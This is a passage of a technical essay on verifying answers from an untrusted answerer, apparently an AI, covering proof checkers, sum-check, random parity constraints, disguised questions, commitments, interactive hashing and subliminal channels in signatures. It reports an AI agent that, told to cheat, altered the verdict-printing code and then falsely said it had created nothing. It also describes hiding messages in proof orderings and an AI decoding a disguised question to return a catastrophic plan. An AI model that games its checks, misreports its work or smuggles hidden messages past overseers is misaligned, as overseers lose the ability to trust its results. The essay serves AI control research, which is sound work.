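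Proofs of unsatisfiability are a mature technology. Bryant, Battleman and Heule recall in *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) that early developers found bugs in their SAT solvers long after release, because the solvers reported that a formula was unsatisfiable without a proof that anyone could check. The main track of the annual SAT Competition has required these proofs since 2016, and wrong results there are now rare.

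But the proofs can be very long. Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026), in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, ran solvers on the 400 problems from the 2025 competition. CaDiCaL, a leading single-threaded solver, had up to 5,000 seconds per problem and produced 156 proofs with a median size of 0.5 GiB, or roughly half a billion bytes. The largest was 14.1 GiB, and each took at most a few minutes to check. A parallel solver running on 3,072 cores for up to 300 seconds per problem produced proofs with a median size of 128 GiB. The largest was about 2 TiB, for a formula with only 273 variables.

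Unless NP = coNP, every proof format requires long proofs for some formulas. The checker's work therefore no longer has a polynomial bound, although checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it.

The checking program also has to reject false claims from a dishonest answerer. Philipp found errors in three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, that could make them accept false claims. Fichte and Szeider found that an unverified program for checking counts reported a wrong number for 7 of 91 certificates. A checking program with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness is safer. Philipp had AI agents write several, including one for LRAT that handled proofs of up to 4.6 GB at about the speed of the fastest unverified program.

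In a test of these defences, the LRAT checker rejected all five kinds of fake proof, but the code around it was vulnerable. An AI agent told to cheat changed the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. The project's automatic safeguards accepted this change and two similar ones until Philipp added a check that stops all three.

A proof of uniqueness also gives the answerer a new choice, because a true claim has many valid proofs. Even in the two-step example, the first step can list the two constraints in either order, which can encode one bit. Twenty steps that don't depend on one another can appear in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, enough to encode 61 bits. To block hidden messages, the checker should therefore let only the checking program read the proof, then delete it.

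### Proving the number of survivors interactively

Interactive proofs can avoid both the long certificate and most of this new freedom. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990, lets a fast checker confirm how many solutions a formula has. If the checker already holds a survivor and confirms that the count is one, then no second answer survived.

The protocol first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The polynomial equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other assignment, so adding up its values over all assignments gives the number of solutions.

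In the example, the two constraints fix x2 = 1 and x3 = x1, which leaves only a = x1 and b = x4 free. The formula simplifies to "(a or b) and not a", and its polynomial is

f(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a).

All calculations are modulo a prime, here 101, but negative numbers make the steps easier to follow:

1. The answerer claims that the four values of f add up to 1. It leaves the first variable open and sends g(X) = f(X, 0) + f(X, 1), which is 1 − X².
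2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 1 and draws a random number, say 5. The answerer must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) equals g(5) = −24.
3. The answerer sends h(Y) = f(5, Y), which is 16Y − 20. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = −24, draws another random number, say 7, and calculates h(7) = 92.
4. The checker calculates f(5, 7) itself. The result is (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 5) = 92, so it accepts.

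The checker only ever evaluates f at one point, however many assignments there are. With n variables there are n rounds.

Suppose the answerer had falsely claimed two survivors. It could have sent the constant polynomial 1 in the first round, since 1 + 1 = 2. But this agrees with the correct polynomial, 1 − X², only at X = 0. Unless the checker draws 0, the answerer must defend another false claim, and the next round works the same way. In the last round, the checker calculates the true value itself. The answerer must not know the random numbers in advance, because it could then send false polynomials that match the correct ones at those points.

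*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof that a false claim passes with probability at most nd/p, where n is the number of variables, d is the polynomial's degree, and p is the size of the field, here the prime. In the example, f has degree 3, so the bound is 6/101, or about 6%. The prime must also be larger than any possible count, because otherwise p + 1 survivors would look like one. For a 100-bit answer, a 127-bit prime is large enough. With that prime, 10,000 variables, including helpers, and a degree of 4 in each, the usual round-by-round argument puts the chance of error below 1 in 10^33.

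When the answerer's claim is true, its messages are also nearly forced, because only one polynomial is correct in each round. If the answerer sends a different one, it has to defend a false claim from then on, and the checker will almost certainly reject it. Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues (2019), in *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, call this property unambiguous soundness and credit the notion to Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, note that the property holds even if the answerer has unlimited computing power. So if the checker accepts only one way of writing each polynomial, an answerer that tries to hide a message in the proof will almost certainly fail the check.

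The main obstacle is how much the honest answerer has to compute. Knowing there is one survivor isn't enough to produce the right polynomials. After the first round, the sums use values other than 0 and 1, where f is usually not zero even if the assignment doesn't lead to a solution. In the example, f(5, 0) = −20, although no survivor has x4 = 0. For a large formula, these sums can have exponentially many terms, and no known method computes them quickly in general.

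In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) say that such protocols are not used in practice because of the computation the prover must do. Textbook provers list all the possibilities. The paper's prover instead uses a protocol similar to sum-check and binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent Boolean functions. It takes only a constant factor longer than computing the count without a proof. The checker's running time was negligible, and its error probability was at most 10^−10. But the prover is practical only when the diagrams stay reasonably small.

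An answerer that can prove counts also makes random constraints unnecessary. The checker can confirm the number of solutions N, draw a random number r from 1 to N, and find the r-th solution in dictionary order by asking how many solutions begin with a given string of bits. Suppose r = 5 in the six-solution example. Three solutions begin with 0, so the fifth is the second of those that begin with 1. Two begin with 10, so its second bit is 0. Only one begins with 100, so its third bit is 1, which leaves 1010. Every draw yields a solution, and each solution is equally likely. For an n-bit answer, this takes about n proven counts.

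### Proving that a solution is the lightest

With random weights, the checker must verify that every other solution weighs more than the submitted one. Solver proofs can show this too, by refuting the claim that a different solution has the same total weight or less. Philipp's checkers accept such proofs of optimality, but the proofs can also be enormous. Some problems always have a much shorter certificate.

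The simplest case is choosing two items out of four. If the weights are 3, 7, 2 and 5, the lightest solution is items 1 and 3. Both weigh less than either of the items left out, so any other pair must be heavier. The checker can easily see this, and it can also spot a tie. For example, if item 4 weighed 3, it could replace item 1 without changing the total.

Perfect matchings in bipartite graphs need a slightly more elaborate certificate. Suppose three workers, A, B and C, must each do one of three jobs, and the checker draws a random weight from 1 to 18 for each of the nine possible pairings. The answerer submits a matching and a price for every worker and job:

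| | Job 1 (price 0) | Job 2 (price 0) | Job 3 (price 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A (price 4) | **4** | 9 | **7** |
| Worker B (price 5) | 6 | **5** | **8** |
| Worker C (price 3) | 11 | **3** | 10 |

The submitted matching gives job 1 to A, job 3 to B and job 2 to C, for a total of 4 + 8 + 3 = 15. The checker first confirms that no pairing weighs less than the sum of the numbers assigned to its worker and its job. Every perfect matching uses each worker and each job once, so its total can't be less than the sum of all six assigned numbers, which is also 15. The submitted matching is therefore one of the lightest.

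A different matching could tie with this one only if every pairing in it had a weight equal to the sum of its two prices. The pairings that meet this condition are in bold. To look for a tie, the checker repeatedly finds a worker or job with only one bold pairing left, accepts that pairing, and removes the worker and the job. Job 1 can only go to A. With A gone, job 3 can only go to B, and C must do job 2. Each step had only one option, so no other matching ties.

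If the pairing of B with job 1 weighed 5 instead of 6, the prices would still be valid, but that pairing would also be bold. C would still have to do job 2, but A could do job 3 and B job 1, which also gives a total of 15. In general, if the procedure gets stuck with at least two bold pairings for every remaining worker and job, we can follow bold pairings, alternating between those inside and outside the submitted matching, until we complete a cycle. Swapping the pairings along that cycle gives another matching with the same total.

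The checker can therefore recognise every tie and draw new weights. By the isolation lemma, at most 1% of draws need replacing if the weights range up to 100 times the number of possible pairings. Parity constraints that leave a second answer in at most 0.5% of the draws with any survivors take about 100 draws to produce one answer, and the checker still can't tell which answers were the only survivors.

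The arithmetic must be exact, because rounding could hide a tie or create a false one. Whole-number weights always allow whole-number prices, so exact arithmetic is easy here. The prices are not unique, since adding 1 to every worker's price and subtracting 1 from every job's price gives another valid certificate. The checker should therefore keep the prices private, as it would a solver's proof.

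Such prices exist because of linear programming duality, a theorem that pairs certain minimisation problems with maximisation problems that have the same best value. Here, the lowest total weight of a matching equals the highest total of valid prices. Duality gives equally convenient certificates for other problems whose solutions are the corners of a shape with a manageable description, such as the totally unimodular problems mentioned earlier, but fast algorithms can usually solve these problems anyway. If every lightest solution to an NP-complete problem had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.

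For this kind of problem, the checker can take away the answerer's choice of solution with very few failed draws, but it seldom needs an answerer. With 1,000 workers and 1,000 jobs, checking the prices takes about a million comparisons. Finding the lightest matching from scratch takes on the order of a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

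## Does it help to keep the constraint secret?

The checker also has to decide when the answerer learns the constraint. It can announce the constraint before the question is final, draw it afterwards and show it to the answerer, or hide it until the answer is in. Hiding the constraint prevents the answerer from planning around it, but also means the constraint can't affect which answer the answerer picks. It only makes most answers fail.

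Suppose a question has N = 1,024 solutions, scattered at random, and the answerer favours a fraction β = 1% of them, or about ten. The checker uses ten parity constraints, so each solution survives with probability p = 1/1,024, and one survives on average. The answerer submits a surviving favourite whenever it can, and otherwise any other survivor it can find.

| When the answerer learns the constraint | Rounds with an accepted answer | Favourites among accepted answers |
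|---|---|---|
| Before the question is final | up to 100% | up to 100% |
| After the question is final, before answering | 63% | 1.6% |
| After answering | 0.1% | 100% |

### Announcing the constraint first

The first row assumes that the answerer, or an ally, can influence the question. In the earlier example, an ally who knew the fixed constraints could get two particular reviewers chosen by placing them correctly on the list. An ally could also succeed with much less control. Suppose the ally can only reorder the items in the question, and each new order acts like a fresh draw of the ten constraints. A favourite survives in about 1% of orders, so the ally has to try about 100 orders for a favourite to survive, and about 270 for it to be the only survivor. A list of 40 items has about 8 × 10^47 orders, far more than the ally needs. The checker would then receive a unique answer that the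 answerer's side had picked in advance, perhaps with a valid proof that it is unique.

The checker needs to keep the constraint secret only until the question is final, so that nobody can tailor the question to it. If either side suspects the other of adapting its choice, a commitment can rule that out.

### Showing the constraint before the answer

Let λ = Np be the average number of survivors. The bound derived earlier puts the probability that a given solution is the only survivor between p(1 − λ) and p.

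Adding this up over the βN favourites, a favourite is the only survivor with chance between βλ(1 − λ) and βλ. Adding it up over all N solutions, there is exactly one survivor with chance between λ(1 − λ) and λ. So among the draws that leave exactly one solution, the share of favourites lies between

β(1 − λ) and β/(1 − λ).

With ten constraints λ is 1, and these limits say nothing. A few more constraints bring them close together:

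| Constraints | λ | Favourites among sole survivors, for β = 1% | Draws needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/2 | 0.5% to 2% | 2 to 4 |
| 13 | 1/8 | 0.88% to 1.14% | 8 to 9.1 |
| 17 | 1/128 | 0.99% to 1.01% | 128 to 129 |

Ten constraints still limit the answerer, even if it picks its favourite whenever several solutions survive. If it submits an answer whenever it can, then by the earlier calculation for second survivors, favourites make up at most β/(1 − λ/2) of the accepted answers. This bound is 2% here, however the solutions are arranged.

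Computer scientists have used the same calculation to correct for solvers that are biased rather than hostile. A SAT solver tends to find some solutions much more often than others, and many solvers return the same one every time. In *Near-Uniform Sampling of Combinatorial Spaces Using XOR Constraints*, Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman add random parity constraints, let the solver find a solution that satisfies them, then block that solution and run the solver again. If it finds another, they discard the draw and start over. The solver's bias doesn't affect the result, because the method keeps a solution only if no other solution satisfies the constraints.

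They tested this by drawing 200,000 samples from a formula with 48 solutions, so each solution should have come up about 4,167 times. All 48 counts stayed close to that number. The best alternative sampler returned 32 of the solutions about 2,900 times each and the other 16 about 6,700 times each. On a logistics problem with 512 solutions, the alternative found only 256 of them in 100,000 samples and returned one of those nearly 60,000 times, while the method with parity constraints stayed close to the expected 195 for each. However, this method relies on the solver's report that there is no second survivor, which an untrusted answerer would have to prove.

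### When only a few answers are dangerous

To guard against a few harmful answers, a checker doesn't need to isolate a single solution. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes showing an untrusted AI a random hash constraint strict enough to rule out all the harmful answers but loose enough to leave some harmless ones.

If the constraint passes one string in M, and D of the N valid answers are dangerous, the chance that a dangerous answer survives is at most D/M. By pairwise independence, the chance that no valid answer survives is at most M/N. Both are small when M is much larger than D and much smaller than N. For example, suppose the valid answers are the 138 billion ways to choose 20 items out of 40, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. With 24 parity constraints, M is about 17 million, so the chance that a dangerous answer survives is at most 0.006%, and the chance that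 no valid answer survives is at most 0.013%. On average, about 8,200 valid answers survive. The answerer can choose freely among them, but almost certainly none is dangerous.

When M is close to N, about one random answer remains valid. Fischer compares this to a quantilizer, a proposed AI that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one.

It is hard to know that D is small. In the comments on the post, Gwern argues that harmful answers may be common even if nobody selects for them. In Gwern's example, a plan for curing cancer includes databases with default passwords, and strangers use them to copy the AI. An ordinary plan leaves out precautions against this unless someone asks for them, so a random valid plan would probably be unsafe too. Fischer replies that removing hostile selection is still very useful, but accepts that the method only suits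 goals for which most satisfactory answers are safe. Another commenter doubts that most satisfactory answers are safe for any task ambitious enough to change the world's strategic situation.

Gwern also worries that even one free binary choice could be enough if the AI used it to pick the less secure of two databases. Another commenter replies that two survivors only let the AI choose between two random plans, not control a detail of its choosing. If half of all valid plans use each database, an AI with a free choice always gets the database it wants. With two random survivors, it gets that database about three times in four, still well above the one in two it would get with a single survivor. A second survivor therefore matters more when many plans would suit the answerer than when only a few would.

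### Hiding the constraint until the answer is in

Now suppose the answerer has to submit a solution before it sees the constraint. Let q(y) be the chance that it submits the solution y. The hidden constraint was drawn independently of that decision, so y passes with chance p whatever it is. The checker therefore accepts y with chance q(y)p and accepts something with chance p. The share of y among the accepted answers is

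q(y)p/p = q(y).

The accepted answers follow the answerer's preferences exactly, so if it submits only favourites, the checker accepts only favourites. With ten secret constraints, the checker has to reject about 1,023 answers for each one it accepts. An honest answerer fails just as often, because it can't search for a string that meets a condition it hasn't seen. Adding constraints raises the rejection rate but doesn't change the mix of accepted answers.

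Random weights with a hidden target total behave the same way. In the six-solution example, weights from 1 to 8 give every pair a total from 2 to 16. A hidden target picked at random from 1 to 16 has exactly a 1/16 chance of matching any given pair's total, so every pair is equally likely to pass.

Hidden randomness works well in the sum-check protocol, where the checker's numbers must stay secret until the answerer has sent its polynomial, because false claims fail the random test far more often than true ones. With a random constraint, however, every submission is a valid answer, and the answerer's favourite is no more likely to fail than any other.

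The result depends on the checker drawing a new constraint after each rejection. If the checker keeps the same hidden constraint and allows more attempts, the answerer can try its ten favourites first, but in 99% of cases none of them will pass. It must then try the other solutions until one passes, so favourites again make up about 1.6% of the accepted answers, as if the checker had shown the constraint. But when only one of 1,024 solutions satisfies the constraint, finding it this way takes about 500 attempts, whereas an answerer that saw the constraint could find it directly.

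The checker could also demand a list of different solutions and pick one at random. The answerer has about ten favourites, so they can make up at most about 2% of a list of 500. But the answerer could fill a list of ten with favourites, so the list must have many more entries than the answerer has favourites, and the checker may not know how many that is.

### Hiding what the answer will mean

Secret randomness can be more useful if it changes how the checker writes the question. Suppose the answerer wants to pick the first two of the four reviewers. The checker secretly shuffles the list, asks for any two, and undoes the shuffle afterwards. The answerer can still submit 1100, but it doesn't know who is in the first two places, and each of the six pairs is equally likely to be the result. Unlike a parity constraint, the shuffle never removes all the solutions.

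Halberstadt (2021), in *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment*, proposes this for much more general questions. The idea is to translate each question into a pair of graphs, G1 and G2, for which the AI has to match up the vertices so that two vertices are joined in one graph exactly when their partners are joined in the other. The checker protects the question as follows:

1. It draws two secret random relabellings, M1 for the vertices of G1 and M2 for those of G2.
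2. It gives the AI only the relabelled graphs and asks for a matching between them.
3. It applies M1, then the AI's matching, then M2 in reverse. The result matches G1 to G2.

Suppose G1 is a ring of four friends, Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, each of whom knows the two people next to them, and G2 is a ring of four seats. Eight seatings put every friend next to the people they know, and the answerer wants Ann in seat 1. After the relabelling, Ann could be any of the four points in the ring, so she is equally likely to end up in each seat, whatever matching the answerer returns.

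This works even if the answerer recognises both graphs. Any two valid matchings between the graphs differ by a symmetry of G1, a rearrangement of its vertices that preserves all its connections. The relabelled graph is the same whichever of these symmetries the secret relabelling includes, so each valid matching is equally likely after the checker decodes the answer.

This problem is graph isomorphism, and Halberstadt's assumption that every other search problem can be translated into it is probably wrong. Its exact difficulty is a major open problem, according to *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020). Babai (2015), in *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that solves it in quasi-polynomial time. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every problem in NP could be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which most complexity theorists don't expect.

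### Recognising a disguised question

SAT can be translated into related graph problems, such as finding a copy of one graph inside a larger one, but the solutions to these problems may differ in ways that relabelling cannot hide.

Suppose reviewer 1 has a conflict of interest with reviewers 2 and 3, and the answerer must choose two reviewers who have no conflict with each other. The valid pairs are 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. However the checker shuffles the list, reviewer 1 is the only one with two conflicts and reviewer 4 is the only one with none, so an answerer that has the original list can always choose reviewers 1 and 4. It can't tell reviewer 2 from reviewer 3, because swapping them leaves the question unchanged. In general, the relabelling randomises the choice only between solutions that a symmetry of the question maps to one another. Large questions about the real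 world may have few or no such symmetries.

For those questions, the method relies on the answerer not knowing what the question is about. Halberstadt describes how this could fail. If many of the questions include all of Wikipedia, the AI could notice the same large pattern recurring in its graphs, decode it, and find an article about itself that describes a common test problem. It could then wait until it receives that problem, work out which relabelling the checker used, and return a solution that will start a nuclear war once the checker decodes it. Halberstadt has no idea how likely this is.

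Working out the relabelling of a known graph is a graph isomorphism problem, so Babai's algorithm can solve it. Real networks can be recognisable even from a rough copy. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, took a map of who followed whom on Twitter, with the names removed, and compared it with a map of contacts on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They found the right place in the Twitter map for a third of the people who verifiably had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12%. Less than 15% of these people's relationships appeared on both sites.

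Someone who helps to write the question can make it easier to recognise. In *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007) showed that seven new accounts, with random links between them, were enough to create a findable pattern in a network of 4.4 million people. After the names were removed, they could find the pattern and use it to identify an average of 70 people they had targeted. An ally of the answerer could plant a similar pattern in a question so that a secret relabelling wouldn't disguise it, although nobody can tailor a question to an unpredictable parity constraint.

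One commenter on Halberstadt's post similarly objects that the disguise is useless if the AI can predict the original graph, either because it has enough information about the world or because the problems contain enough detail about it. The commenter suggests an AI whose only goal is to find the simplest proof, with no goals about the future, but says that getting such an AI is harder than setting up a training environment that ignores the future. Another commenter argues that the more information people give the AI, the more likely it is to find a solution that exploits their flaws, and that building a safe superintelligent solver of this kind would already require solving the alignment problem.

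### Hiding the question completely

Cryptographers have studied a stricter goal, in which the answerer learns nothing about the question except its length. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* describes a weak player, A, who turns a question x into a disguised question y, sends y to a powerful player, B, and works out the answer to x from B's reply.

Some problems have a structure that lets the checker hide its original question. Suppose the checker needs the exponent x for which 2^x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. It secretly draws a random number r, here 7, and calculates that 2^7 leaves 7. It multiplies the two remainders to get 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves 8, and asks for the exponent that gives 8. The answerer returns 3. The remainders repeat every ten exponents, so the checker calculates 3 − 7 + 10 = 6, and 2^6 = 64 leaves 9 as required. Because r is random, all ten possible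 questions are equally likely whatever x is, so the answerer can't tell which one the checker started with.

A fast checker probably can't hide an NP-hard question from a single answerer and still get the answer. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports a result by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian that the checker can't hide everything but the question's length unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Mu and Vasudevan, in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, extend this result to proofs that leak a negligible amount of information. They leave open what is possible if the checker only has to hide the question from an answerer with limited computing power.

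Complete hiding is possible with several answerers that can't communicate with one another during the exchange. Mu and Vasudevan credit Beaver and Feigenbaum with showing that such schemes exist for every function. But a function has only one correct value for each question, so a checker whose question has many valid answers would first have to specify which one it wants.

A disguise can also make the question harder for an honest AI. Planning problems are a common test of this. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the disguised version of a block-stacking task replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3". The logic is unchanged, and *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) notes that a symbolic solver can find and verify a plan whatever the names are, but language models may depend on them. In *Frontier Large Language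 Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), the older model GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary planning tasks and none of the disguised ones. Translating a whole question into unlabelled graphs would remove far more of its meaning than changing a few names.

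## What does committing to randomness add?

Hiding a constraint or disguising a question helps only if nobody can change the hidden value later. A commitment prevents that change, but it doesn't show how the sender chose the value. Its benefit therefore depends on who commits and when.

### When the checker commits

The checker can compute all its constraints from a short random seed, using a public program. If it commits to the seed beforehand and opens the commitment after receiving the answer, anyone can recompute the constraints and confirm that the checker used them.

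Unless the checker commits to its randomness in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it kept drawing constraints until it got the result it wanted. Suppose it wants the first two of four reviewers chosen. Three random parity constraints leave exactly one of the six possible pairs in 37% of draws, so they leave this particular pair in about 6%. The checker would need about 16 private draws on average to find constraints that leave only this pair, and they would look as random as any others.

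The checker has to commit before it knows the question, because otherwise it could make the 16 draws first and commit to the best one. It must also publish only one commitment, or it could later open whichever was convenient. The same seed should determine any redraws, so that the checker can't choose a new seed after a round without an answer.

If the checker already knows the question, an outsider can supply part of the randomness. The checker commits to a string, say 0110, the outsider publishes another, say 1011, and the checker opens its commitment. Adding the strings bit by bit modulo 2 gives the seed, 1101. The seed is random if either party chose its string at random, because neither knew the other's string when choosing. The checker can still refuse to open the commitment to avoid an unfavorable seed, so outsiders should treat a refusal as cheating.

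All this protects outsiders from the checker. If several solutions survive, the answerer can still choose among them.

### When the answerer commits

Suppose the answerer commits to 1100, and the checker then reveals that the first and third bits must be equal and the second must be 1. Without the commitment, the answerer could switch to 0101, the only valid answer that meets both constraints, but now it can only open 1100, which fails the first.

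The answerer still chooses which answer to commit to, so the accepted answers follow its preferences, as they do when the checker hides the constraint and redraws it after each failure. Committing to the answer instead of submitting it openly mainly protects the answerer, because the checker can't tailor the constraint to an answer it hasn't seen.

*Inaccessible Entropy* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2009) explains that a commitment can't be secure against both a sender and a receiver with unlimited computing power. Either a powerful enough receiver could read it early, or a powerful enough sender could open it in two ways. If the answerer may have far more computing power than the checker, the checker's commitments should be impossible to read early, and the answerer's impossible to open in two ways, with any amount of computation.

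### Interactive hashing

Interactive hashing makes the answerer reveal almost everything about its string, one bit at a time. Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues (1998), in *Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation*, introduced the method, which uses the same parity sums as the Valiant–Vazirani reduction:

1. The answerer chooses a string of n bits and keeps it secret.
2. The checker sends a random subset of the positions and asks whether the string has an even or odd number of 1s there.
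3. The answerer replies, and the checker sends the next question.
4. After n − 1 questions, exactly two strings fit all the replies. Both parties can work out what they are, but only the answerer knows which one it chose.

Each question includes the bit at its own position, leaves out all earlier bits, and includes a random selection of the later ones. The reply to one question therefore can't be worked out from the replies to the others, so each reply halves the number of possible strings.

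Suppose the answerer holds 1100. The checker asks about bits 1, 3 and 4, and the answerer replies "odd", which leaves eight of the 16 strings. It replies "odd" again for bits 2 and 3, which leaves four. It replies "even" for bits 3 and 4, which leaves only 1100 and 1011.

A cheating answerer might make up its replies as it goes, without a string in mind. But two strings can both remain only if every question gives them the same parity, and that depends on the questions, not the replies. If their last bits differ, each question gives them the same parity with probability 1/2, so both can remain with probability 1/2^(n−1). If their last bits are the same, one question always separates them.

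Now let S be any set of strings that the answerer favours, fixed before the questions start. It contains fewer than |S|²/2 pairs, so the chance that both candidates end up in S is less than

|S|²/2^n.

For example, if the answerer favours a billion 100-bit strings, the chance that both candidates are among them is below one in a trillion, whatever the answerer replies.

### Why the questions come one at a time

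This bound is useless when S contains more than 2^(n/2) strings, and for such large sets it matters that the answerer can't see the later questions. The full list of questions determines the positions where the two candidates will differ, which are the last three in the example. An answerer that saw the whole list first could try its favourites one by one until it found one that became another favourite when those positions were flipped. If one string in a thousand is a favourite, scattered at random, this takes about a thousand tries. Naor and colleagues call such cheats "late choosers".

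Haitner and Reingold (2012), in *A New Interactive Hashing Theorem*, prove that asking one question at a time prevents this when S is a small enough share of all strings. Their proof uses a successful cheat to hit a random target string. It runs the cheat and, for most of the questions, rewinds it and tries another question whenever the reply doesn't fit the target. It asks the last few questions without rewinding. If the cheat gets two favourites with probability ε, the target is one of them with probability at least ε² divided by a fixed power of n. But a random target is a favourite with probability only |S|/2^n. So ε can't exceed

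√(|S|/2^n)

by more than a factor that is a fixed power of n. If S contains 2^(3n/4) strings, for example, the chance of cheating falls exponentially as n grows. The original proof by Naor and colleagues had ε¹⁰ in place of ε², which gives a much weaker bound.

The guarantee limits the answerer's control over the two candidates together, but the answerer can always choose one of them by picking a string at the start and replying honestly. That string always passes because in interactive hashing the answerer says whether each sum is even or odd. In the Valiant–Vazirani reduction, the checker's coin decides this, so a string the answerer prefers may fail.

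The other candidate is a random string, which is usually not a valid answer. If the question asks for a choice of 20 items out of 40, a random string is valid about one time in eight. If the checker tossed a coin to pick one of the two candidates and accepted it if valid, about 89% of the accepted answers would be the answerer's string. For most hard questions, valid answers are far rarer, so the figure would be close to 100%.

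### Answers that exist but nobody can find

Naor and colleagues designed interactive hashing for a different purpose, commitment, where the answerer only has to be unable to open the commitment with the second candidate. The answerer chooses a random string x, applies a one-way permutation to it, and uses the result as its string in the protocol. A one-way permutation is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that never gives two strings the same result. To open the commitment later, the answerer must show a string that the permutation turns into one of the two candidates. It already has x for its own candidate, but finding a string for the other would require reversing the permutation.

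The answerer can therefore commit to a bit by sending one more message that links its candidate to 0 or 1. Even a checker with unlimited computing power can't tell which candidate the answerer can open.

Haitner, Reingold and colleagues give a simpler example of the same idea:

1. The checker picks a random hash function from a collision-resistant family, for which nobody can feasibly find two strings with the same hash.
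2. The answerer chooses a random string and sends its hash.
3. The answerer reveals the string.

If the string has 1,000 bits and the hash has 256, an average of 2^744 strings share each hash. So after the second message, the checker still lacks at least 744 bits of information about the string, on average. This missing information is the real entropy of the third message. But an answerer with limited computing power can produce only one string that matches the hash, so the entropy accessible to it is practically zero. Haitner and colleagues call the difference inaccessible entropy.

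Once the answerer sends the hash, it can give only one answer, although a huge number satisfy the constraint. Before then, it could have chosen any of the 2^1000 strings. Limiting the answerer to one answer this way doesn't require isolation or a proof that no second answer exists, but it works only if the answerer can't find collisions.

### Hidden messages in signatures

Devices that sign Bitcoin payments use commitments by both sides to remove a choice of this kind. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the problem to plans for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a host country needed to check that messages contained only the agreed information. If two ciphertexts decrypt to the same correct message, the sender can convey a secret bit by choosing between them, and the host sees a correct message either way. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

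He also showed that digital signatures can carry much more. Many signature schemes use a nonce, a random number that the signer should use only once, and every nonce gives a different valid signature. In one scheme, the signer could use the nonce to hide a message as long as the signed message.

The nonce can also leak the signing key. In the Schnorr scheme, part of the signature is

s = k + ed,

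where k is the nonce, d is the secret key, and e is a number that anyone can compute from the message and the public data. With small numbers and arithmetic modulo 101, let k = 37, d = 20 and e = 5. Then s = 137, which leaves 36. An outsider who can predict that k is 37 only has to solve 36 = 37 + 5d to find that d is 20. Without the outsider's secret, the nonce looks random.

A device can also leak its key a little at a time. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, describes a chip that tries about 16,000 nonces for each signature until one encodes 14 chosen bits. Ten are part of a 160-bit key, and the other four identify which part. At 10,000 nonces per second, the search takes less than two seconds. If the chip picks the part at random each time, an outsider needs about 54 signatures on average to collect the whole key.

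This is mainly a concern for hardware wallets, devices that keep the key away from the internet. Bitcoin Optech (2024), a technical newsletter, points out that malicious software on an ordinary computer could simply send the key to the attacker.

### Choosing the nonce together

Here the device is the answerer, and the host, the computer or phone it works with, is the checker. Wuille (2020), in *Overview of anti-covert-channel signing techniques*, compares several ways for them to choose the nonce together. In one that withstands most of the attacks he considers, the messages go as follows:

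1. The host draws a random number t and sends the device the payment details and a hash of t. The hash commits the host to t.
2. The device calculates a first nonce, k₀, from its key, the payment and the hash. It sends R₀, a public version of k₀ from which nobody can feasibly recover k₀. This commits the device to k₀.
3. The host reveals t.
4. The device confirms that t matches the hash, then signs with the nonce k₀ + t.
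5. The host checks that the signature is valid and that its public nonce equals R₀ plus the public version of t.

The last check works because adding the public versions of two numbers gives the public version of their sum. The host can therefore confirm, without learning k₀ or the key, that the device used t. Since the device fixed k₀ before it saw t, the final nonce is random even if k₀ was not.

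Leaving out either commitment, or sending the messages in a different order, allows an attack:

| How they choose the nonce | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The device chooses it alone | An outsider who can predict the nonce learns the key from one signature |
| The host reveals t first, and the device adds it to k₀ | The device picks the final nonce it wants and works out k₀ backwards |
| The host reveals t first, and the device adds a hash of R₀ and t | The device tries about 256 values of k₀ to control eight bits of the signature |
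| The device sends R₀ first, and the host reveals t without having committed to it | The host gets two signatures that use the same k₀ and calculates the key |

The last attack shows why the checker must commit too. Using the small numbers again, let k₀ = 37 and d = 20. With t = 10 and e = 5, the signature is 46. If the host asks again with t = 30 and e becomes 8, the signature is 25. Subtracting t from each signature gives the host k₀ + 5d = 36 and k₀ + 8d = 96, so 3d = 60 and the key d is 20. In the five-step version, k₀ depends on the hash of t, so a different t also gives a different k₀.

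The BitBox02 and Jade wallets use a variant in which the device adds a hash of R₀ and t instead of t. Poelstra and Nick, who helped develop this variant, say in *Anti-Exfil* that the host should then delete its random number so that nobody can use it to undo the randomisation. In 2020 Wuille did not believe anyone had a security proof for any of the schemes he compared.

The host can't use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else that a signature hides nothing. Schneier explains that in an earlier protocol by Simmons, the host could insert its own message by carefully choosing its share of the nonce. Simmons called this the Cuckoo's Channel. Wuille considers the host's influence over the nonce harmless in a wallet because the host has no secrets to leak.

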